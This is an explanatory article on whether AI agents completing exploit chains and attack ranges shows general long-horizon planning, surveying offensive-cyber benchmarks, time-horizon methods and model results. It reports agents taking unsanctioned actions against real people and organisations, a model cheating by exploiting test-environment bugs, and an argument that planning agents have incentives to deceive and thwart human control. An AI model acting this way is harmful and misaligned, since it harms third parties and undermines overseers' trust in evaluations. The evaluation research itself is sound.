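# Do exploit chains show that AI agents can plan over long horizons?

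## What an exploit chain is, and what it is taken to show

An exploit chain is a sequence of steps, each making the next possible, that ends in a breach of a computer system's security. In 2026, AI systems completed long chains in test environments without human help. Those results bear on whether AI systems can now plan long tasks in general. The answer matters because some prominent AI researchers regard long-range planning as the ability that would make an AI system hard to control.

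### Agents, flaws and exploits

An agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It calls a tool (to run a command or read a file, for example), reads the result and decides on the next call, until it stops or its budget runs out. The software around the model is the harness, which supplies the tools, manages the model's memory and sets its limits. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on long tasks and reports a recurring finding that a given model finishes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. A completed attack is therefore the result of both the model and its harness.

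A vulnerability is a flaw that could let someone break a system's security rules, whether or not those rules are written down. It can come from faulty code, but CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a reference page from an organization that coordinates the handling of security flaws, also lists configuration choices and unexpected interactions between systems.

An exploit is an input or program that uses a software flaw to cause an unauthorised effect, such as reading a file the user has no right to see. Practitioners describe writing one as "programming the weird machine", a phrase that *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) tries to define precisely. The idea is that a flawed program contains a second, accidental machine besides the one its developers designed, and an attacker can program it. On this view, writing an exploit resembles programming in an awkward, undocumented language.

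An attacker seldom achieves the full effect at once. The first gain is usually a primitive, a partial capability that later steps build on. It might be only the ability to change one small value that the program relies on. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker works from the flaw through increasingly strong primitives to real harm. Along the way, the attacker has to get past mitigations, the standard defences that make flaws harder to exploit. The paper lists "sustained progress over long horizons" among the demands of the job. A task's horizon is the number of decisions and actions it takes from start to finish.

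### Two things called a chain

One meaning of "exploit chain" is this progression from flaw to primitive to full effect within a single piece of software. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes it as a ladder on which each tier enables the next. It can fairly be called a "single-target chain."

A network chain crosses from machine to machine. The attacker gets a foothold on one computer, finds something there that gives access to another, and continues until reaching the target machine. Each step can be simple. Much of the difficulty is in remembering which access came from where and judging which of many possible routes is worth trying. One link of a network chain may itself be a single-target exploit, but skill at one kind of chain doesn't guarantee skill at the other.

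A capture-the-flag task, or CTF, is a self-contained hacking puzzle solved by retrieving a hidden string. A cyber range is a simulated network on which evaluators can stage and score a multi-step attack. *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US standards agency NIST, presents ranges chiefly as a safe place for people to train. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) now runs AI agents on them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported this Anthropic model's progress on CTFs separately from its larger gains on multi-step attack simulations. The separation is sensible because a CTF may require a chain of exploits or only one trick.

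### Five dependent steps

An example from outside computing shows why dependence between steps is hard to handle. A historian wants to copy a document held in an archive.

1. She gets a pass at the front desk.
2. The pass admits her to the catalogue room, where she finds the number of the right box.
3. With the number she orders the box, which arrives the next morning.
4. The next morning she collects the box by showing the pass she used for the order.
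5. She copies the document.

The desk offers a day pass, which the clerk hands over at once, and a named pass, which requires a form and an hour's wait. Either pass lets a visitor enter the catalogue room and place the order, but the day pass expires at closing time, and the order lapses with it. A historian who chooses the day pass finishes the first three steps an hour ahead of a colleague who waits for the named pass, but then she cannot do the fourth. Her choice looked fine when she made it, and if the archive admits each visitor only once, she cannot correct it.

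In an exploit chain, a primitive that is easy to get early can be the wrong one for a later step. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call such a choice a myopic trap, and they tested its effect on a small language model, LLaMA 3.1 8B. The model had to answer questions by moving from fact to fact through a web of linked facts. When it took whichever move looked best at each step, it often fell into the trap on its first move. Keeping several routes open helped little, because the model still ranked them by the same short-sighted score. Simulating where each move would lead before choosing one helped a good deal. When the researchers chose the first move themselves, all three methods did equally well after the right move and failed after the trap.

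They also prove that for any agent that chooses each move only by its immediate appeal, there is some task on which it gets no reward while the best route gets an arbitrarily large one. This is a worst-case result, and LLaMA 3.1 8B is far behind current models. The work shows what a trap does to an agent that cannot see past it, but not how many real attacks contain one.

### Planning, execution and search

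Planning is choosing and ordering subgoals based on what later steps will need. Execution is carrying out steps that are already decided. Search is trying options and keeping what works, with or without a plan. The historian could get her document by any of these.

A model can execute a long series of steps without planning. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated execution by giving models both the plan and the knowledge they needed. Each model had a list of words paired with numbers, and at every turn it looked up a word and added its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that had to answer without intermediate reasoning, was getting fewer than half of its totals right within 15 turns. With reasoning allowed, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in one go. Counting completed steps alone would make this result look impressive,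 even though the task involved no planning.

Search depends on being able to recover from a failed attempt. If the archive lets the historian come back, she can take the day pass, lose a day, and get the named pass on her second visit. Exploit tests often allow such retries. In ExploitGym, for example, the agent may reset its target to a clean state and try again. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, treats exploit work as industrial in scale when an organisation's output depends mainly on how much text it pays its models to process. One condition for this, according to Heelan, is that an agent can search the space of solutions with suitable tools and no human assistance.

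*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) applies to language models an exact test of planning from an older branch of AI research. Let γ(s, a) be the state that results from taking action a in state s, if that action is possible there. A plan a₁, …, a_T is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes, so that s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t) exists for each t, and if the final state s_T meets the goal. The day-pass plan is invalid because its fourth action is impossible in state s₃, so γ(s₃, a₄) does not exist.

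A sequence of actions can meet this definition by luck. The researchers made that less likely by ending an attempt at the first impossible action. Under that rule, no agent solved more than 40% of the solvable tasks, whereas the best set-up solved 78% when the model wrote out a complete plan in advance. The gap is odd, since an agent acting step by step could have written the same plan first and then followed it. Instead, the agents changed things far more often than they inspected them. One of the four models was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, now several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's best agents. The more lasting finding is that an agent's score depends heavily on whether a wrong move ends the attempt or only uses up some of its budget.

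### What each looks like in a record

If someone logged everything the historian did, planning would be visible before anything went wrong. She would ask how long orders take, then spend an hour on a form that doesn't help her at steps two or three. The sign of planning is early effort that is useful only later. With search, the log would include a day pass, a refusal at the collection counter, a second visit, and only then the named pass. With pure execution, she would go straight to the right counter each time without asking questions, but she would have no idea what to do if a counter were closed.

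A clean run is the hardest to interpret, because a planner and a person following memorised instructions can leave identical logs. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that an agent's success alone cannot distinguish a deliberate plan from memorisation or chance. Declaring a plan does not settle the question either, because the agent may not follow it. When agents in the study declared a plan and then worked in an ordinary harness, they carried out the declared steps in order in fewer than half of runs on three of four benchmarks. They followed longer plans less often. On one set of web tasks, a DeepSeek model kept to 73% of its shortest plans and 6% of those with more than ten steps. Abandoning a bad plan can be good planning, so the result is mainly a reason to distrust declared plans.

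We can learn more about whether an agent is planning by changing its situation than by reading its log. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) proposes feeding an agent different kinds of error through its tools and watching whether it changes strategy to suit the error or just repeats the failed call. The paper describes the test but reports no results yet. In the archive example, the equivalent would be a notice at the front desk saying that boxes now arrive within the hour. A planner would then take the day pass, while someone following remembered instructions would still fill in the form.

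### From chains to planning, and from planning to risk

The argument that exploit chains are a warning about AI in general rests on two inferences. One, the planning inference, is that an agent that succeeds at chains has a general ability to plan over long horizons. It starts from the claim in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that each of the institute's cyber ranges "requires sustained planning and execution capability". It also needs the further claim that an agent that can plan on a range can plan anywhere.

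The risk inference goes from general planning ability to autonomy risk, the risk that an AI system pursues harmful courses of action that nobody asked for. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make a strong form of this inference in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, arguing that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive humans and thwart human control. They add that tests are unlikely to reveal this in sufficiently capable agents, and conclude that developers should not be permitted to build such agents.

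Either inference can fail while the other holds. Cohen and colleagues could be right that general planners would be dangerous, but if agents complete chains by searching quickly in a field they know well, the chains are not evidence that such a planner exists. If the chains do show general planning, an agent might still plan only towards what its user asked for and stop when told to. Ability and inclination are different properties and need different evidence. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one security challenge, and one model took 17 of them. Counting completed chains would not have revealed this. The incident also suggests that an agent with only narrow security skill could do harm unasked, so autonomy risk might be real even if both inferences fail.

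How strongly a completed exploit chain is evidence of general planning ability depends on how much more likely a planner is to complete it than an agent that cannot plan. If agents that cannot plan would often complete the same chain, given enough attempts, the success is weak evidence.

There are three readings of agents' success at exploit chains. On the general-ability reading, agents complete chains because they can organise long tasks of any kind, and security is one field where evaluators have measured this. On the domain-skill reading, they succeed because the models are well suited to security work. For example, Willison (2026) quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who describes finding vulnerabilities as a matter of "implicit search problems" and notes that an exploit's success is simple to test. On the step-reliability reading, which draws on the work of Sinha and colleagues,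 agents get further mainly because they make fewer mistakes per step, and small gains in accuracy lead to much longer runs.

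## How chained attacks and task length are measured

Evaluators mostly use different tests to measure how far AI agents get through attack chains and how long a task they can finish. The chain tests are few and large, and an agent's score is the number of stages or full runs it completes. Estimates of task length come from dozens or hundreds of smaller, self-contained problems for which researchers know roughly how long a human expert needs. This difference affects what the results can show about planning, because the timed tasks are not always chains, and researchers seldom have good measurements of how long the chains take a human.

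Scores also go out of date within months. The papers that describe their tests most fully came out in spring 2026, and OpenAI's models released since September have done far better.

### Exploits within a single program

Early tests of AI hacking relied on capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles. Cybench, a typical example, has 40 of them. Such puzzles mostly use flaws that someone has planted in a fairly small program. By May 2026, the most capable models did well on many existing benchmarks, as Wang and colleagues noted when they introduced ExploitGym.

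AISI keeps its own collection of CTFs, sorted by difficulty. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at such tasks 73% of the time. In a later comparison on the hardest tasks, which The Decoder covered, Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. GPT-5.5's score was within the margin of error of Mythos Preview's. By February 2026, every leading model solved all of the basic tasks, so those tasks were no longer informative.

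ExploitGym uses 898 real flaws instead. Of these, 520 are in ordinary applications and code libraries, 185 are in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser) and 193 are in the core of the Linux operating system. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the developers' fix. It then has to build an exploit that runs code with privileges it should not have. The test therefore covers a chain against a single target, but not the discovery of flaws.

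For an attempt to count as a success, the agent must submit a secret string that only a working exploit can reach, and a second AI agent must then judge from the record that the exploit used the flaw named in the task.

The second condition lowers the scores considerably. Mythos Preview obtained the string on 226 tasks, but only 157 counted. GPT-5.5 obtained it on 210, and only 120 counted. In the cases that didn't count, the agents had got in through a different flaw, usually one they noticed while studying the first. The stricter count makes sense for a defender who wants to know how dangerous a particular flaw is, but it is less clearly suited to measuring planning. A good planner would drop a poor route for a better one, which counts as a failure under the official score.

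Wang and colleagues checked two AI judges against human labels on 58 runs. One matched every human label, while the other twice wrongly accepted an exploit of an unrelated flaw. Only the second judge scored Mythos Preview's runs, so the figure of 157 may be slightly high.

Each agent had one attempt of up to two hours at each flaw, with standard mitigations switched off. Far fewer exploits worked with the mitigations on. Mythos Preview succeeded on 17% of the flaws and GPT-5.5 on 13%. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54 flaws, and none of the other four models succeeded on more than 15. Mythos Preview's successful runs averaged 55 minutes and about 225 calls to the model, while GPT-5.5's averaged 50 minutes and 257 calls.

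The two best models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had only 91 successes in common. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by 22 to 12 on the Linux flaws, despite having a lower total. If one general ability decided the results, we might expect the stronger model to have solved more of the tasks that the weaker one solved. But luck would also reduce the overlap, since each agent had only one try at each task.

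Nobody knows the highest achievable score on ExploitGym, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. All the agents' runs together, including some with a six-hour limit, solved 239 tasks.

A count of finished exploits also doesn't show how far the failed attempts got. Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench to measure that progress. It uses 41 flaws in V8 and awards up to 16 flags for each. The flags are grouped into five tiers, with tier 1 the highest.

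| Tier | What the agent has shown | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Its input reaches the flawed code | 2 |
| 4 | Its input sets off the flaw | 3 |
| 3 | It has primitives that work inside the engine's protected area | 4 |
| 2 | It has primitives that reach outside that area | 5 |
| 1 | It controls what the program does next, and finally runs code of its own choosing | 2 |

Agents attack V8 with its normal defences on, but they are given the developers' fix, which shows where the flaw is. A program does all the grading, so an agent can't earn a flag by claiming success. To earn a flag for a primitive, an exploit has to handle random values newly created by the grader in all three rounds.

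Lee and Brumley limit each run to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of model output and one tool call. They chose turns over hours because some models respond much faster than others. They point out that ExploitGym's two-hour limit gave some models about eight times as many turns as others.

Each model had three runs per flaw, and the headline score combines the best of the three. By that measure, Mythos Preview reached the top flag on 18 of the 41 flaws in May 2026. It usually finished the chain between turns 110 and 200. Its average cost across all flaws was $204 per run. On the 18 flaws where it succeeded, the median was two successful runs out of three, so a score based on single runs would be lower.

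None of the eight publicly available models reached the top flag in the shared harness. GPT-5.5 reached it on one flaw in OpenAI's own harness, where its runs also cost about a fifth as much. Lee and Brumley also found that sending the agents reminders during a run reversed the order of two models on tier 3. With reminders, GPT-5.5 built tier-3 primitives on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8.

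OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 4 September 2026. According to Alex Goryachev, it scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for the previous model. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on OpenAI's published figures, adds that the score fell from 100% to 39% on a version of the benchmark, apparently ExploitBench, rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities.

Memory, or at least familiarity, may explain much of that drop. Older flaws often come with public discussions, and sometimes with complete exploits, which a model may have read in training. An agent that remembers how a chain goes does not have to plan it. The newer flaws could also simply be harder.

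These percentages are hard to compare with Mythos Preview's 18 out of 41. Socket cautions in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the cyber results reported for GPT-6 Astra follow different scoring rules and are not interchangeable. For example, a percentage might include credit for the lower tiers.

Testing agents on current products makes it harder for them to rely on memory. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models on offensive security, reports results on FrontierCyber. This set of 226 challenges uses real software and hardware, with no planted flaw and no route laid out in advance. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

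Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were not very accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any in the hardest group, Elite. Judgements of difficulty seem to be only a rough guide to what an agent will find hard. This also complicates the use of time horizons, which measure difficulty by human effort.

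### Attacks across a network

AISI's ranges are the best-known tests of network chains. According to The Decoder, one of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company with about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking all of it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

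In April 2026 AISI gave each agent up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, completing all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the other seven attempts must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16 steps.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. AISI reports that the checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

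The newer checkpoint was also the first model to finish AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, completing it in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The first checkpoint had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so AISI drew no conclusion about its skill with industrial systems. Long tests often have this problem, because an agent that fails early is never tested on the later steps.

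A range can also separate models that perform similarly on isolated tasks. The Decoder covered an AISI comparison that included DeepSeek V4-Pro, a downloadable model. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed at the level of Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of 70 separate cyber tasks, but fell below the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range The Last Ones. GLM-5.2, another downloadable model, did about as well as Opus 4.5 on that range. DeepSeek V4-Pro's weaker result there might reflect poor planning, but it might equally come from small errors that add up over 32 steps, or from a harness that suits the model badly.

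GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in that comparison, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. But the range had a weakness as a test of planning. AISI had planted a route through it, so an agent that kept trying had a fair chance of finding it.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no attack route planted in advance. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. Agents start with a goal and administrative control over the research part of the network, but they get no guidance on how to reach the goal.

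GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end; a technical fault stopped the twelfth. An agent with a true success rate of 75% would have only about a 3% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row, so luck is not a good explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, despite its strong performance on The Last Ones. AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have changed this result.

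Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. These are the agents' own running times, so they are not comparable with the 20 expert hours for The Last Ones. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder but could not say by how much. Building a network and breaking into it are different jobs, so it is meaningless to compare GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run, a little over five hours, with the five months AISI spent building the range, as some news reports did.

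AISI also observed the two Astra models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, combining what they had learned on different systems, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI calls this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it on its earlier ranges. This behavior is better evidence of planning than the number of finished runs, because the results of an experiment are useful only in later steps. AISI's description doesn't show how often the agents ran experiments to inform later steps and how often they just tried things until one worked.

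The result has some limits as a measurement. A configuration mistake gave the agents more initial access than AISI intended, so the range did not properly test whether they could get in from outside, which is the first part of the chain. No security team was watching, and AISI ran the models without their usual cyber safeguards.

Irregular's CyScenarioBench has ten long scenarios, each a complete attack that requires planning, adaptation and recovery when a step fails. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

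The difference between the two models was much smaller when Irregular gave them short, well-defined tasks. Average success rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks, from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, and only from 51% to 52% on avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra may have done so much better on the long scenarios because it plans better. It may instead have made slightly fewer errors per step, which can be enough to double the number of completed attacks.

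In September 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen published a ranking of 18 models by how well they attacked a live network. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports scores of 80 for Claude Mythos, 49 for Grok-4.5 and 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13. The ranking no longer held after Booz Allen paired Sonnet 5 with cheap additional software.

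### From success rates to a time horizon

A step on one range is not equivalent to a step on another, or to a flag in ExploitBench. The time horizon is meant to put tasks on a common scale, based on how long a human expert would need to complete them.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses the method on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It first pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records their times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an estimate if METR has no reliable times. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results, which gives the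 agent's chance of success for any length of task.

Let t be the time a human expert needs, and let h be the agent's 50% time horizon. The predicted chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where β is a positive number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p(t) is one half, which is why h is called the 50% horizon. The formula uses the logarithm of time, so each doubling of a task's length raises the exponent by the same amount, β ln 2, and that rise lowers the chance of success. Going from one minute to two counts as much as going from four hours to eight.

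For an agent with h = 4 hours and β = 1, the formula predicts success on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The agent's 80% horizon is therefore one hour. In general, the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). If β were 0.6 instead, the curve would be flatter and the 80% horizon would be only about 24 minutes. A headline that quotes a time horizon therefore needs to include the success rate.

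The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a person. An agent with a four-hour horizon does not necessarily work for four hours, and METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Even among tasks close to an agent's 50% horizon in length, its success rate depends a lot on the particular task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Length therefore explains only part of what makes a task hard for an agent.

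METR thinks its human times are longer than professionals need in their daily work, because its experts start each task without knowing the project, and someone who already knew it would probably be quicker. Counting only successful attempts may make the times too short, since a task that most people gave up on gets the time of the few who finished it.

METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. It treats searching a huge amount of material for a few rare items in the same way. Its example of a long task is fixing a complicated system where each repair uncovers a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

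Under this rule, searching for flaws in different parts of a program doesn't become a long task just because the hours add up, since many agents can search at once. An exploit chain is much harder to divide because nobody can use a primitive before someone has built it, so chains fit METR's idea of a long task well. But the number of hours doesn't measure how many decisions depend on earlier ones. A twelve-hour task could contain forty such decisions, or three and a great deal of reading.

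### Time horizons for cyber tasks

AISI calculates time horizons from self-contained tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit weaknesses. It has timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. Its headline figure is the 80% horizon with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes, meaning that AISI would expect the model, with that budget, to succeed on 80% of similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

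In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which raises the implied growth per year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, though AISI had few models to work with. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

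The February figure is close to the rate for software work in general. AISI used METR's results, excluding Mythos Preview, to calculate that the 80% horizon on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. That is roughly a 7.2-fold increase per year.

AISI limits these tasks to a budget of 2.5 million tokens, far below the 100 million it allows on its ranges, and uses a simple harness. Both choices lower the scores. AISI accepts this because it wants to compare models over time, and because without the cap the latest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

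Even with the cap, AISI is running out of long tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview succeeded on all six every time. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of them, and on the sixth too once AISI removed the cap. A fitted curve can't show where success falls to 80% if success hardly falls in the data. It would be difficult to tell a true horizon of 15 hours from one of 150 using these tasks alone.

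AISI left the ranges out of its published horizons because it had only two of them at the time. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished a 20-hour attack 6 times out of 10, which would suggest a 50% horizon of a little over 20 hours. That figure would depend on one simulated network, for which the time a human would need is itself an estimate, and on a token budget forty times as large.

METR has more long tasks. In the version of its task suite introduced in January, 31 of the 228 tasks take at least eight hours (METR, 2026). That is still too few for the newest models, and in May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR was finding capabilities harder to measure as they improved.

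The scale may be uneven at the short end as well. METR's formula assumes that tasks get harder for an AI at a steady rate as the logarithm of human time increases. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Outside that range, the assumption held fairly well. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

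If AISI's cyber tasks follow the same pattern, models will have passed through the easy stretch quickly, and part of the fast doubling will come from the task-length scale rather than from better models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's result of 16 minutes falls within that stretch. This objection does not apply to the later results from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on tasks of eight hours or more.

The measured horizon also depends on what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It normally scores such attempts as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the attempts gave 71 hours, with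 an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

The judges in ExploitGym faced a similar choice when an agent got in through the wrong flaw, and the rule for those cases reduced GPT-5.5's score from 210 to 120. The choice here changes the estimated length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete by a factor of more than twenty.

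## The view that exploit chains reveal a general ability

According to the general-ability view, an agent finishes a long exploit chain because it can organise long work of any kind. Anthropic, AISI and the ExploitGym researchers have each made a claim that supports part of this argument, though nobody quoted in this section makes all of it.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the skills to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and add that the same improvements made the model better at fixing flaws.

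Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. If Anthropic did not aim for this improvement, the cause must be something broader. But such a large jump in one area counts slightly against this view. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber benchmarks, which mostly test exploit development.

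AISI's claim is about its test ranges, which it says require sustained planning and execution. It contrasts them with CTFs, which test specific skills in isolation even at expert level, whereas a real attack joins dozens of steps across many machines. In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues instead interpret an agent's behaviour. Mythos Preview kept exploiting new flaws well after two hours, which they take as a sign of "extended, coherent reasoning over many sequential steps".

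### The argument from varied and dependent steps

Put together, the case runs as follows.

1. The steps of a chain differ in kind, so an agent that is good at only one of them will not finish.
2. The steps depend on one another, so the agent has to choose each one with later steps in mind.
3. Some steps fail, and the agent then has to revise the rest of its route.
4. No memorised recipe covers the whole chain.
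5. So the agent must have some ability to choose, order and revise steps that is separate from its skill at any one of them.

The general-ability reading identifies this ability with general planning.

Exploit chains do require varied skills. On AISI's range The Last Ones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), an agent has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal login details, move between machines and work out how an unfamiliar program operates. Chains within a single program vary too. Lee and Brumley write that each step up their ladder demands different reasoning and different technical skills. But these can be counted as separate skills or grouped together as hacking, just as boning a fish, making a sauce and baking bread are different skills that all belong to cooking.

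Dependence between steps is weaker evidence of planning than it first appears. In a corridor of locked doors where each room contains the key to the next, every step depends on the one before, but anyone can get through by picking up each key as they find it. Looking ahead matters only when a bad choice causes trouble later, as with the historian's day pass. Some tests include such choices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes branching decisions in Irregular's CyScenarioBench. On long scenarios of this kind, agents fail in ways that short tasks do not reveal, such as taking the wrong branch or following a plan to a dead end.

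There is good evidence that agents change course. Wang and colleagues found a few ExploitGym runs in which the agent concluded that the flaw it was given could not be exploited and looked for an entirely different way in. They also describe a run in which GPT-5.4 received an input that crashed only a debugging version of V8 and did no damage to the normal version. The agent established this, worked out what the flaw depended on, and built and tested a first primitive. It then tried to read the secret directly. When that failed, it went back to building stronger primitives until it could run its own code.

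That run looks like planning, although an agent that simply tries the next idea after each failure could produce a similar record. The researchers had also switched off several standard defences, and GPT-5.4 failed when they switched them back on. Other models rarely got far enough to try a different approach. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often judged the flaw unexploitable and stopped early.

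### How much a recipe could cover

Carlini and colleagues argue that tests on previously unknown flaws rule out recall, because those flaws cannot have been in the training data. This is right about the flaws, but the methods used to exploit them may not be new, since the same few methods work on many flaws.

Lee and Brumley saw agents use what they call "technique-level recall", drawing on familiar types of flaw and familiar ways of building primitives, much as a human researcher would. The random values in Lee and Brumley's grader stop an agent from pasting in a finished exploit, but not from reusing a method.

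The best evidence that models aren't following a complete recipe comes from a single exploit. For one of the flaws in ExploitBench, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, quote Seunghyun Lee, who had privately discussed the same plan with the person who wrote an earlier exploit. The two had dismissed it as too complex, and Lee knew of no public information on the specific technique. So Mythos Preview probably put the plan together itself, and then carried it out. This is one case, picked out because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

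Cheng and colleagues also tested models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. They used 12 contracts whose exploits became public only after every model's training data ended. With eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12. Smart contracts are very different from a browser engine, so the model's success is harder to attribute to familiarity with one type of target.

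The evidence suggests that agents know many of the parts of an exploit chain and can assemble them in an order they haven't seen before, which already involves some planning. The Decoder reports that Lee read through the Mythos Preview transcripts and compared the model to a "fairly competent" browser security researcher. That is high praise for its specialist skill, but many people with that skill would struggle to plan an unrelated project.

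### Success across classes of flaw

Lee and Brumley also found that, for the eight publicly available models, the class of flaw strongly predicted how far an agent got. Several could build primitives from flaws in which V8 treats one type of data as another while handling WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript. None of the eight built a primitive from a flaw in V8's compiler, which turns JavaScript into fast machine code while a program runs.

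Lee and Brumley's explanation is that the WebAssembly flaws are easier to reason about. The relevant code is in one place, and the route from the flaw to a first primitive is short and well documented. With a compiler flaw, the agent has to follow a program through several rounds of optimisation and account for when each part gets compiled.

Mythos Preview's 18 full exploits were more spread out. Six used WebAssembly flaws, three used flaws in the compiler family, and nine used flaws from a historical baseline set. Lee and Brumley conclude that once a model has the underlying reasoning ability, the class of flaw largely stops predicting success.

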